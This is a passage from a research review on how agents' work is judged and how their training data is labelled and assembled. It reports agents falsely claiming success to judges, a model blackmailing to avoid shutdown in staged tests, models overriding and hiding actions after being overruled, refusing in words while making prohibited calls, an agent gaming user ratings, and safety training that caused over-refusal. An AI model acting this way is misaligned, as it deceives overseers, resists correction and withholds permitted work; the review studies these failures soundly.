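The benchmarks' own rule-based checks were much stricter than the experts. One task asked for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. The agent replied in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, and the check marked the answer wrong because it accepted only the park's name. Model judges tended to be too lenient. An agent told to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box put the right cereal in the cart and stopped without buying it, but the judge recorded a purchase. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted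 the claim.

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebJudge, a judge designed partly to avoid this problem. It leaves out the agent's final message because the researchers found that these messages often contained false claims. A model first lists the task's requirements, then scores each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance. It uses the list of actions and the screenshots that scored at least 3 to decide whether the agent succeeded. The researchers compared its decisions with human labels for six agents' attempts at 300 tasks on live websites. At least two people labeled each attempt, and a third settled any disagreement. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, WebJudge agreed with the human labels 85.7% of the time.

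They also tested WebJudge on the expert labels from *AgentRewardBench*.

| Judge | Share of its passes that experts also passed | Share of the experts' passes that it passed |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, with the agent's reasoning and a text outline of the last page | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| WebJudge with GPT-4o | 73.7% | 71.2% |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 82.0% | 47.8% |

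None of them did well on both measures. If the experts would pass 270 of 1,000 attempts, roughly the proportion here, the rules would pass about 151 of the good attempts and 29 of the bad ones. The GPT-4o judge in the second row would pass about 224 good ones and 97 bad ones. By the measure in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the remaining signal is 0.52 for the rules and 0.70 for GPT-4o. If the errors were random, the more lenient GPT-4o judge would therefore provide better feedback for training.

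But the errors aren't random. An agent can learn to write that it applied the filter, though the rules don't reward it for that. Lù and colleagues put more weight on the first column because an agent trained on wrongly passed attempts learns to repeat them.

Strict rules can also rank agents in the wrong order. Experts judged that the GPT-4o agent succeeded on 31.3% of all tasks and the Qwen2.5-VL agent on 22.3%. Under the rules, the rates were 16.3% and 19.5%, which put the Qwen2.5-VL agent ahead.

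Models were worst at judging side effects. GPT-4o caught 92% of the attempts in which experts saw a risk of side effects, but about 92% of its warnings were false alarms. The experts' labels may also be less reliable here, since the 89.3% agreement is for success only, and whether an unnecessary click could have done harm is more open to interpretation than whether the cereal was bought.

### How often professionals agree with each other

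When the work has no single right result, experts agree much less. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on work such as legal documents, sales forecasts and engineering designs. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which came from 44 occupations. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared an agent's finished files with a human expert's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took them over an hour.

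The researchers, at OpenAI, measured agreement between two graders as

$$A = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - |H_1 - H_2|\right]$$

Two graders' agreement is scored as 1 if they make the same choice, 0.5 if only one of them calls a tie, and 0 if one prefers the agent's work and the other prefers the human's. The professionals averaged 71%. Two graders who picked among the three answers at random would average 56%, so the professionals were only about a third of the way from chance to full agreement.

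This disagreement means that an expert's label may be wrong. Suppose one piece of work in each pair is always better, nobody calls a tie, and graders make independent mistakes. Then 71% agreement means that each professional is right about 82% of the time, so even a perfect grader would match a single professional on only about 82% of comparisons. A developer who trains a reward model to agree with one expert 95% of the time would be training it to repeat some of that expert's mistakes.

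Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in taste, because the graders also considered structure, style and appearance. Adding more experts shows how opinions differ on these points, but it won't produce a correct answer. If the developer knows what the user wants, a written rubric could settle some of these points in advance.

Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a person's. So experts should find it harder to agree on which piece of work is better as agents improve.

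Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automated grader, which cost far less than the professionals and agreed with them 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which they agreed with each other. But the grader was built on GPT-5, and it agreed with people less often when it judged work by OpenAI's more capable models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own output.

All these graders saw only the finished files, which don't show whether the agent took its sales figures from a colleague's private email. A security specialist who knows nothing about sales may be the best person to check the trajectory for that.

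### Crowd workers and public votes

Public voting sites ask ordinary users which of two agents did better. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) is one such site for agents that use live websites. A user submits a task, two agents with different underlying models attempt it, and the user votes after seeing an animated recording and a log of the steps. The study recruited crowd workers through Prolific as its users and paid them about $8 an hour on average. It kept 109 votes from 98 people.

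The researchers gave 25 of the tasks to new workers to see how stable the votes were. These workers spent an average of 57 seconds on each choice.

| Comparison | All votes | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Two new workers agree | 57.6% | 83% |
| The new workers' majority matches the original vote | 63.2% | 100% |

Most of the disagreement was about when to call a tie. Anupam and colleagues conclude that people ranked the agents in much the same order but differed on how big a gap has to be before one agent counts as better. That is encouraging for training on comparisons, since a reward model can learn from a consistent order even if people use different thresholds for ties. These percentages aren't comparable with the 71% for professionals, because *GDPval* gives half credit when only one grader calls a tie.

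Workers who have seen the same recording can agree and still be wrong, because a vote doesn't remove errors they share. One concern is that the votes gave the highest rating to an agent built on DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the five models that couldn't process images. In a separate test, the same model consistently misled users about closing pop-up banners that it couldn't identify. The ranking is uncertain because it rests on only 109 votes, and the study doesn't show that false reports won any of them. But a worker who spends a minute on two attempts has little time to check what an agent claims.

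The workers also marked individual steps as correct or incorrect and explained what went wrong. The researchers used these marks to find common problems, such as pop-ups and CAPTCHAs, which they then studied separately. The marks would need more care if used as rewards, because workers judged each step against the agent's own stated goal for it, so a step that efficiently pursued a bad goal could count as correct.

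Voting has since spread to agents that use a whole desktop. In *CoArena* (2026), users submit tasks with their own files and choose blind between two attempts. Unlike a crowd worker or an outside expert, the user knows what they meant by the task. They may still be unable to judge the result, particularly if they asked for help because they couldn't do the task themselves.

None of this shows whether crowd workers can replace experts on long records. Anupam and colleagues compared crowd workers with one another and with models, while Lù and colleagues compared experts with rules and models. Neither study had a crowd worker and an expert judge the same attempt, and the tasks and questions differ too much to compare the two sets of figures directly. A developer could test this by having both groups judge a few hundred of their own agent's records, then inspecting the environment to see who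 was right whenever the groups disagree. Some cases where they agree also need checking, because both groups could be wrong.

### Summaries, replay and criticism

Several methods can make a long record easier to judge. *TraceSIR* (2026) uses language models to condense the record, look for the causes of problems and write a report. The way WebJudge selects screenshots could help people as well as models, particularly with agents like OpenAI's Operator, whose attempts often run to more than 100 screenshots. A model can also criticise the attempt and point out suspicious steps.

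Replay lets the labeller restore the environment to its state after any step, which can make the first mistake much quicker to find. If the finished attempt is wrong, the labeller checks the state halfway through. If that state is fine, the mistake came later, and if not, it came earlier. Each check halves the range, so a record of 32 steps takes five checks. This works only if the damage stays visible, so it would find the overwritten notes but not a mistake that the agent later reversed.

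The clearest test of such help comes from the WebJudge study, though the judges were models. An earlier method, WebVoyager, gave the judge all the screenshots and the agent's final message. Using o4-mini as the judge for both methods, Xue and colleagues found 78.7% agreement with human labels for WebVoyager and 85.7% for WebJudge. WebVoyager's agreement fell sharply on longer attempts, while WebJudge's stayed fairly high even at 80 steps. WebJudge's selection of screenshots probably helped, but the method also dropped the final message and listed the requirements, so the selection can't explain the whole improvement.

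*BrowserArena* includes a smaller test in which extra material reduced agreement with the original votes. GPT-4o matched those votes 79% of the time with only the log, 68% with both the log and the recording, and 48% with only the recording. The test had 25 tasks, so the gap between the first two figures is only about three tasks. The judges in both tests were models, so neither test shows how much a human labeller would gain from the extra material.

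OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, described earlier, is closer to the human case. The researcher who worked from AI agents' investigations found fewer broken tasks than the engineers who reviewed the same tasks separately. This wasn't a controlled test of the agents' help, since the groups differed in other ways and nobody knows how many tasks were actually broken. But it suggests that reviewers with a model's report can reach different conclusions than those without one.

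The main risk of giving labellers the same summary is that they will all tend to miss the faults it omits. In an invented example, a labeller who reads the full record catches 70% of bad attempts, and different labellers miss different ones. A summary includes the fault in 80% of bad attempts, and a labeller who relies on it catches 95% of the faults it includes and 10% of the others.

| Labellers per attempt, by majority vote | Bad attempts caught from the full record | Bad attempts caught from the summary |
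|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 78% |
| 3 | 78% | 80% |
| 5 | 84% | 80% |

The summary helps a single labeller, but with five it does more harm than good, because nearly all of them miss whatever it leaves out. It would still be the better choice if it sped up labelling enough for the developer to cover many more attempts.

A labeller can catch a model's false criticism more easily than an omission from its summary. If the model names the step and quotes the evidence, as the annotators did for *TRAIL*, the labeller can check that step and reject the criticism within a minute. But the labeller has no reason to check a search that returned five names if the summary never mentions it.

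Developers can limit the damage by having some labellers judge without help. In *LH-Bench* (2026), for example, people compare two agents' designs side by side without seeing a language model's scores for the designs. Developers can also have each labeller record a judgement before seeing the model's criticism, then allow them to change it. They can then count how often the criticism changed a judgement and check the environment to see how often the change was correct.

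## Does feedback on conversations carry over to agents?

Labelling a long record of an agent's work is slow, but developers already have millions of human judgements of chatbot answers. A model trained on those judgements might also behave well when it uses tools, or a reward model trained on them might be able to score an agent's attempts. Success in one wouldn't guarantee success in the other, because a model can learn good behaviour from a reward model that can't recognise a good tool call.

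### Misconduct in staged offices

The best-known case of feedback on conversations failing to carry over to agents comes from tests in which an agent can reach its goal by doing something clearly wrong. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* described how Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor in a simulation to avoid being shut down. In one version, an agent that handles email learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Other tests give the agent a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

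*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this misconduct largely to a gap in Anthropic's training data. The vast majority of the data meant to teach the Claude 4 models good conduct was RLHF data from ordinary chats, with no tool use. The researchers think the models hadn't learned how to behave in the staged office and so fell back on patterns from their pretraining text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

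Two results fit this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Extra training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or the other staged situations.

The researchers also considered whether faulty rewards elsewhere in training had encouraged the misconduct. They reject this partly because misconduct kept falling during further reinforcement learning. But the run they describe used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so it is weak evidence about training on coding and other skills. Faulty rewards in that training may still have contributed, because in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study of reward hacking, misconduct that began with cheating on coding tasks persisted in agent work even after feedback on conversations.

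### Examples close to the test helped less than advice

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on examples close to the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, then used a language model to select about 10,000 transcripts in which the agent behaved well. Training Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate these transcripts reduced its average misconduct rate across the three tests only from 22% to 15%.

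They also tried selecting transcripts with the preference model, the reward model Anthropic used for RLHF. This did even worse, though they don't give the figure. The researchers think the preference model was a poor measure of good conduct in this setting. The result is direct evidence against using a chat reward model to choose training data for agents.

Training on transcripts in which the agent explained its good conduct worked much better. The researchers produced these transcripts by adding instructions, such as to be transparent and to oppose deception, which they removed before training. In one dilemma, the agent could alter performance data that was being used to judge it unfairly. It reasoned that this would falsify records, and planned to finish its urgent work and object openly to how it was being judged. Training on the best set of these transcripts reduced misconduct to about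 3%.

The most surprising data consisted of chats without agents, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. One user, who protects a power grid from cyberattacks, asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a threshold, suggests faster automatic responses for measures that are easy to reverse, and recommends involving the people responsible for operations.

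| Extra training data | Approximate size (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Staged dilemmas, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Staged dilemmas, good conduct with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, in a larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Chat advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Chat advice, without the final rewrite | not given | 19% |

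Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of staged dilemmas, with about 1/28 of the data. So the chat format probably didn't cause the original failure. If agents could learn good conduct only from examples with tools, the advice shouldn't have worked. More likely, the original chats didn't teach the judgement that the staged office required. That would also explain why transcripts that showed the right actions but little reasoning helped so little.

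The last row supports this. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. Without the rewrite, training on the advice hardly reduced misconduct, even though the format and kinds of questions were the same. Skipping an earlier step that improved the questions made little difference.

These experiments mostly used imitation, not feedback. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same sets of prompts in reinforcement learning, but they don't give figures. Language models wrote the answers, so the results don't show how crowd workers or experts would have done.

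### What unused tools add

In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues changed the chats used to train a model to refuse harmful requests. They kept each user's message but added descriptions of tools, none of them useful for the request, and made the developer's instructions longer and more varied. Training on a mix that included these chats reduced misconduct in the staged tests faster than training on the original chats alone.

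The researchers call this effect "small but significant" when reporting the experiment, but substantial in their introduction. Because they changed the tools and the instructions together, we can't tell how much the tools contributed. Plausibly, a model trained only on plain chats learns to behave well when a prompt looks like a plain chat. If so, it matters that training prompts vary, and including tools is one way to vary them.

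### How far the improvement reached

Training on staged dilemmas improved models' scores on the staged tests but did not make them better behaved in general. Kutasov and colleagues ran an automated assessment covering a wider range of misconduct, and the model trained on advice did best overall, while those trained on the dilemmas showed no similar improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

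All of this comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and the researchers warn that other developers' models may respond differently. The main results cover three kinds of staged misconduct.

Newer models still fail in other scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment and the project lead overrules it. Claude Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13. Both told the team what they had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and hid it in 11. The researchers designed the scenario by searching for failures, partly with Opus 4.5 itself, so these rates don't show how often agents do this in ordinary use. They do show that an agent with a near-zero score on blackmail can still override a decision it disagrees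 with.

Evidence from outside Anthropic suggests that what models write can differ from what they do. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares models as chatbots and as agents with tools. It reports cases in which a model wrote a refusal but made the prohibited tool call anyway. For example, an office agent might tell a user that it can't share a colleague's private calendar, but send it anyway. Someone who judges only the message would reward this behavior. The study therefore distinguishes between unsafe advice, unsafe calls that the software blocks, and unsafe calls that take effect.

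Training directly on agent data can cause a different problem by making the agent less capable. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small language model, before and after training on examples of safe agent behaviour. Its score on a test of tool use over several turns fell from 64% to 17%, and on a second test from 86% to 65%, because the model had learned to refuse or avoid tool calls. Earlier work on the same training data found little loss of ability, but on easier tasks. An agent can avoid leaking a user's calendar by never opening it, so a safety test is misleading without a test of whether the agent still does its job.

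### Can general reward models score a tool call?

Researchers test reward models for agents by giving them pairs of attempts and checking how often the models rank the better attempt higher. The result depends on how the researchers made the pairs and decided which attempt was better.

Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, did this for single replies. They took conversations from seven public collections of tool-use data and cut each one off just before a reply by the assistant. Five language models then wrote alternative replies. A rule scored each alternative by comparing its tool calls with those in the original reply:

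$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\hat{c}}\; \mathbb{I}[\text{same tool}] \cdot \text{sim}(c_i^*, \hat{c})$$

N is the number of calls in the original reply, c\* is one of those calls, and ĉ is a call in the alternative. The similarity is the number of arguments that match exactly, divided by the number of distinct argument names across the two calls. Suppose the original call creates an event with a title, a start time, a length and an attendee. An alternative that gets only the start time wrong scores 3/4. An alternative that creates two events scores 0 because it makes the wrong number of calls.

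This rule is cheap and needs no labellers, but it treats all arguments as equally important, so inviting the wrong Dmitri and giving the meeting a different title count as equally serious errors. Applying the rule also doesn't involve running the alternative call to see its effect.

The researchers built 30,000 pairs from these scores and used nearly all of them to train small language models to pick the better reply. They call the resulting reward models ToolRM. They tested the models on 2,983 other pairs based on a public benchmark of tool use, including harder tasks that take several turns.

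| Judge | How it judges | Right by chance | All pairs | Tasks with several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Scores each reply | 50% | 71.2% | 61.2% |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | Scores each reply | 50% | 70.2% | 59.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Picks a reply, twice | 25% | 64.2% | 41.0% |
| Small language model before training | Picks a reply, twice | 25% | 57.6% | 33.5% |
| The same model trained as ToolRM | Picks a reply, twice | 25% | 71.9% | 52.1% |

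The first two are general reward models. InternLM2 learned from 2.4 million preference pairs covering dialogue, code and mathematics. It almost matched the best ToolRM model overall and beat it on multi-turn tasks. This result looks like strong evidence that general preferences carry over to agents.

However, the scores aren't directly comparable. A judge that picks between two replies is tested on each pair in both orders and has to be right both times, whereas a reward model that scores each reply separately has to get the pair right only once. ToolRM's 52.1% could therefore correspond to an accuracy of 52% to 76% in a single order, depending on how often its choice changes with the order. InternLM2's 61.2% falls within that range, so we can't tell which is better on those tasks.

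Comparing the same model before and after training is safer. Specialised training raised its score by 14 points, so it clearly learned something useful from data about tools. InternLM2, a general reward model, also did much better than chance on tool calls. It is unclear how much of this came from judgements of conversations, because the model was also trained on code and mathematics.

### Judging one step at a time

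A process reward model scores each step of an attempt. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on 984 pairs of possible next steps, drawn from four tool-use benchmarks.

They made the pairs in two ways. For some, a model followed a known correct solution up to a certain step and then proposed its own next action. If that action differed meaningfully from the correct solution, it became the wrong action in the pair. For others, an agent attempted the whole task, and the researchers kept only the failed attempts. A language model then compared each failed attempt with a reference solution, found the first mistake and proposed a correction.

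Either method can mislabel an action, because a task may have several correct solutions. Three language models therefore checked the pairs, and people reviewed some of the cases where the models disagreed. In a sample of 100 pairs the models had verified, people agreed with the labels 96% of the time.

One pair of actions shows why such judgements are difficult. A user asks an agent to copy some files into a backup folder. In this environment the copying tool works only on files in the current folder, so the agent has to change folder first. The wrong action copies the files straight away using their full paths. This looks sensible, and someone who has judged only conversations would have no reason to know about the tool's restriction.

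| Judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Process reward models for mathematics or web browsing | 49% to 53% |
| Small language model (Qwen3-4B), no special training | 49% |
| The same model, trained to imitate correct choices | 57% |
| The same model, trained to reason and then choose | 63% |
| The same model, trained by reinforcement learning | 79% |
| Three commercial language models | 73% to 75% |

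The general models did no better than guessing. They had learned to judge steps in mathematics or on websites, so the result shows that step-by-step judgement learned in one field can fail in another. People often have this kind of result in mind when they say that reward models don't carry over to agents, but it doesn't test whether feedback on conversations does, because none of these models were trained on conversation data.

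The specialised models also had an advantage, because they trained on other examples from two of the four benchmarks. On the other two benchmarks, imitation made the small model about 20% worse in relative terms, while reinforcement learning made it about 22% better. A reward model can therefore fail to carry over because of how it was trained, even when the data and labels would have been good enough.

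The commercial models' scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku were two of the three models that checked the test's labels, which may have favoured them when they took the test. Even so, on one of the four benchmarks all three commercial models scored between 41% and 46%, below chance, while the best specialised model scored 86%. The commercial models may have missed real limits of the tools, like the one in the copying example, or the labels may follow conventions that only a model trained on that benchmark would know.

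### Judging whole attempts

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares complete trajectories. Its benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, has 1,171 pairs covering planning, recovery from errors, refusal of unsafe requests, and tasks for which the available tools don't help. Several models attempted each task with the same tools, and 70% of the trajectories come from these attempts. The researchers introduced mistakes into the rest. In some, they changed only the agent's text, not the tool calls or results, so a judge had to check the text against the results.

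The labels come from language models. Three models scored each trajectory from 1 to 5, and the median became its score. The researchers discarded cases that remained unclear after a further review, then had another judge compare each pair directly. Two people also judged 291 of the pairs and agreed well with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that people can judge these pairs consistently, but not how often they agreed with the models' labels.

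The best judge, the language model Qwen-Plus, was right 70.0% of the time on average, and the best general reward model reached 69.2%. InternLM2, the reward model that did well on single replies, reached 67.0%. The scores are comparable here because results for judges that pick between attempts were averaged over both orders of the attempts.

The general reward models' scores varied by type of task. One of them scored 75% on recovery from errors, slightly above the best language model, perhaps because the record contains explicit error messages. On unsafe requests, the general reward models scored only 49% to 59%, while GPT-5 scored 85%. That category has 51 pairs, so each pair is worth about two percentage points, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

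Some of the judges' mistakes would harm training. They tended to prefer agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that just answered the question, and they sometimes rewarded an agent for repeating a failed call unchanged. When a user changed the request partway through, weaker judges often preferred the agent that had completed the original plan. If the manager moved her meeting with Dmitri from Thursday to Friday, such a judge might reward the agent that booked Thursday.

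The judges' accuracy also fell as inputs got longer. It was fairly stable under 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. Language models that read two attempts together lost the most accuracy, while reward models that score one attempt at a time declined more gradually. The result above 32,000 tokens is probably based on few pairs, because no single trajectory in the collection reached 30,000. Longer tasks are also often harder, so length may not be the whole cause. Still, the average context in EnterpriseOps Gym's office tasks was 89,000 tokens, well beyond the range in which any of these judges did well.

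Wang and colleagues found that general judges have trouble with long attempts. They did not test any reward models trained specifically for tool use, so their results do not show whether those would do better.

### Four differences at once

Feedback on conversations differs from feedback on agents in several ways, and each could explain why a reward model fails.

| Possible cause | In the calendar task | What would help |
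|---|---|---|
| Task | The training data had no scheduling conflicts | Judgements of office tasks |
| Format | The reward model has read prose but not tool calls and their output | The same judgements on transcripts with tools |
| Access to results | Labellers read the closing message but didn't see the calendar | Letting them open the calendar |
| Labeller | Labellers didn't know which meetings could move | Asking the manager's assistant |

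Anthropic's preference model could have failed for any of these reasons. Most of the company's data on good conduct came from chats, so the model had probably seen few similar dilemmas and few tool calls. The labellers may have rated answers without seeing their consequences, or lacked the experience to judge this kind of conduct. Kutasov and colleagues don't say who labelled the data or what those people saw, so we can't tell whether crowd workers caused the failure or whether experts would have prevented it.

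The other experiments narrow this down only a little. Chat advice succeeded, so good conduct can carry over despite a difference in format, though the unused tools suggest that format may still matter somewhat. The staged dilemmas show that matching the task and the format isn't enough if the examples are poor.

None of these studies tests the effect of access to results or of who does the labelling. In the three reward-model benchmarks, the labels came mostly from rules, reference solutions and language models. People only checked samples, and nobody compared people with different skills.

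Research on human labels doesn't show whether feedback on conversations carries over to agents. The crowd workers who trained simulated robots and cars could usually see the result in the clips they judged, and the experts who labelled web agents' attempts could open the website. In both cases, the labellers, the task and the available information all differed from those in chatbot comparisons.

### The missing experiment

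To separate these causes, researchers would need different people to judge the same trajectories with different information. One agent could attempt each of several hundred office tasks twice in a practice environment, and crowd workers and experts would then compare the two attempts. In each group, some people would see only the transcripts, and others could also inspect the resulting calendar, files and sent mail. Nobody should judge the same pair both ways, because having seen the results could influence how they judge the transcripts alone.

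The correct answers would have to come from a source other than the experts with access to results, such as a careful check of the environment against conditions agreed with the person who set the task. Otherwise, those experts would be rated most accurate by definition.

These invented figures show two patterns the experiment might find.

| Labeller | Pattern A: transcript only | Pattern A: with results | Pattern B: transcript only | Pattern B: with results |
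|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker | 62% | 84% | 62% | 65% |
| Expert | 75% | 88% | 66% | 87% |

In pattern A, seeing the results makes up for most of the crowd workers' lack of expertise. The experts' lead shrinks from 13 points to 4, so a developer would gain more by giving crowd workers access to the calendar than by hiring experts to read transcripts. In pattern B, the results help only people who know how to read them, and the experts' lead grows from 4 points to 22. A study that compared crowd workers reading transcripts with experts who could see the results would find a similarly large gap in both patterns (26 and 25 points), so its result wouldn't show which pattern held.

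The change in the experts' lead takes more data to measure than the lead itself, because it combines four percentages, each with its own sampling error. With 500 pairs of attempts, each percentage would have a standard error of about 2 points and the change would have a standard error of about 4 points, so the nine-point change in pattern A would be barely detectable. Using 2,000 pairs would halve the error. Having everyone judge the same pairs would probably reduce it further, since some pairs are hard for everyone.

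Measuring accuracy alone wouldn't be enough, because an agent can learn to exploit a rare mistake that all labellers share. The researchers should also train a separate reward model on each of the four sets of labels, use each one to train a copy of the same agent, and check the agents' work in the environment. The reward models should be the same size and use the same training method, because changing only the method changed the outcome in *ToolPRMBench*.

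The researchers could test conversation feedback directly by collecting another set of labels. They would rewrite each pair of attempts as a request for advice, in which a user describes the office problem and two assistants each recommend one of the courses of action the agent took. The same kinds of people would compare the recommendations, with the same information as before. If a reward model trained on these labels scored the agent's attempts less accurately than one trained on labels for the attempts themselves, the difference in format would be the likely cause, because the tasks, the labellers and their access to results would be the same.

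## How should the data for training an agent be put together?

Developers have to choose training data without knowing how much a labeller's skill matters compared with what the labeller can see, because nobody has measured it yet. According to their technical reports from 2025 and 2026, language models wrote most of the tasks, and programs or other language models graded most of the attempts. The data still contains a lot of human work, but much of it comes from people who weren't hired to label data.

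### What developers report

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained an open language model with reinforcement learning on about 85,000 agent tasks (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025).

| Kind of task | Number | Share | Environment | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | 59% | Real | Written by language models |
| Fixing software | 24,667 | 29% | Real | Taken from the internet |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | 7% | Real | Taken from the internet |
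| General tasks | 4,417 | 5% | Built by a language model | Written by a language model |

*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), a paper on training small agents, cites DeepSeek's report, along with those on Kimi K2, MiniMax M2 and others, as evidence that synthetic data forms the core of agent training. DeepSeek's table supports this for instructions. Language models wrote 64% of them, and none came from real conversations with users. But 95% of the tasks ran on real tools, such as a working search engine.

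For the coding tasks, DeepSeek searched millions of pairs of bug reports and fixes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and built environments from them much as Reflection did. Programmers had written the reports, fixes and tests for their own projects, so DeepSeek got expert work without commissioning it.

A language model built everything for the general tasks. Given a category such as travel planning, it filled a database, wrote tools for searching it, and proposed a simple task with a solution and a checker. If the checker rejected the solution, the model changed one or the other. It then made the task harder. One finished task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a restaurant, with spending limits on the second day that depend on the price of the hotel. Such a plan takes a long search to find but is easy to check. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model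 solved at least once in 100 attempts. This removes impossible tasks, but the same model wrote the solution and the checker, so a flawed task can remain if the model misread the instruction the same way in both.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on an open model from NVIDIA, describes heavier use of simulation. Language models simulated the user, the agent and the tools to produce 1.5 million trajectories for imitation. A separate program generated 279,116 customer service conversations in 838 fields of business, up from 15,588 in five fields for an earlier model.

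Some of the starting material was a set of 565 questions that experts had written about company accounts. The developers swapped in other companies and years, and had language models reword and answer the questions. This produced 366,243 questions with answers, or about 650 for each original. Any mistake in an original question was presumably copied into many of its variants.

Nemotron 3 Super learned human preferences from the scores of a reward model, which was trained partly on public votes between chatbot answers. Nemotron trained on these scores alongside feedback from the checkers, then used the scores again in a final stage.

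*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) gives figures for the balance between the two kinds of feedback. The developers trained several specialist copies of the model, including an agentic specialist that learned from coding, search and command-line tasks with working tools, and an alignment specialist that learned mainly from human preferences. They then had a final copy answer prompts and trained it to choose words more like the relevant specialist would.

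In the first stage of this process, 35% of the prompts went to the agentic specialist and 20% to the alignment specialist. The second stage dropped the agentic specialist and raised the alignment specialist's share to 30%. It also had more prompts, so the overall shares are about 10% for the agentic specialist and 27% for the alignment specialist. These figures describe the last step of training and don't show how many human judgements the model needed.

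Other reports give reasons for automating. Because real agent data is scarce, *K2-Horizon* (2026) introduces a program that turns the name of a field, such as flight booking, into a working environment. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on a research agent from Alibaba, mentions the cost of human annotation.

Automation can also make tasks unrealistically tidy. For one of *K2-Horizon*'s datasets, each request must contain every name, date and identifier the agent needs, whereas a real manager might write "find half an hour with Dmitri" without giving Dmitri's address. Such complete requests probably leave out part of what makes office work hard, since agents in Calendar Gym succeeded far less often when tasks described calendars in ordinary language.

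### Learning from users' reactions

Cursor trains Composer, the agent built into its code editor, on data closer to its users' work. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the training tasks follow the editor's most common uses, and the environments copy real sessions as closely as possible. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says one reason is that a model can sometimes tell it is in a practice environment, and it behaves differently there.

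Cursor also trains its agent on real use. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe releasing a version of the agent, observing how users respond, and turning those responses into rewards. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, Cursor released a new version every five hours. Users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

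These users can see the changed code, but they may keep an edit only because they haven't found the bug in it yet.

The agent also learned to avoid bad ratings by making broken tool calls and by asking unnecessary questions instead of editing. The broken calls probably worked because the software left failed attempts out of training. Leaving them out made sense in the painting project, but it is risky if the agent can cause the failure.

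Cursor had earlier used the same approach for Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types. Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes and programmers typed about as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that people would have rejected. That makes the editor less annoying, but it doesn't show that the remaining suggestions were better.

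### Professionals as labellers

Many companies now pay professionals to write and grade training tasks. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, February 2026) described Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers. Its experts agree on a rubric with others in their field, then use it to grade a model's answers. Mercor was paying out more than $1 million a day, and some experts earned hundreds of dollars an hour. The crowd workers in the web-agent and robot studies described earlier earned about $8 and $15 an hour.

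Companies also sell ready-made tasks. Scale AI's sales catalogue, *Frontier Training Data. Ready Today*, offers office environments, coding tasks with automatic checkers, and recordings of professionals using desktop software. Some tasks need 50 to 100 tool calls. One product teaches agents to ask a question when information is missing, a habit they are unlikely to learn from tidy synthetic requests. The catalogue shows what the company thinks developers will buy, but gives no results from training on the products.

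Workers' accounts suggest that pay and deadlines can affect the data. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes a friend who wrote mathematics problems for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI. He gave a model a problem and its answer, marked the first wrong line in the model's reasoning, and corrected it. The advertised rate was $50 an hour, but half the tasks were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25 an hour. He earned nothing if the model solved his problem quickly.

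That rule rewards people for finding hard problems, but a model can also fail a problem because it is badly worded. The buyer then depends on the reviewers, who earn half as much, to catch those.

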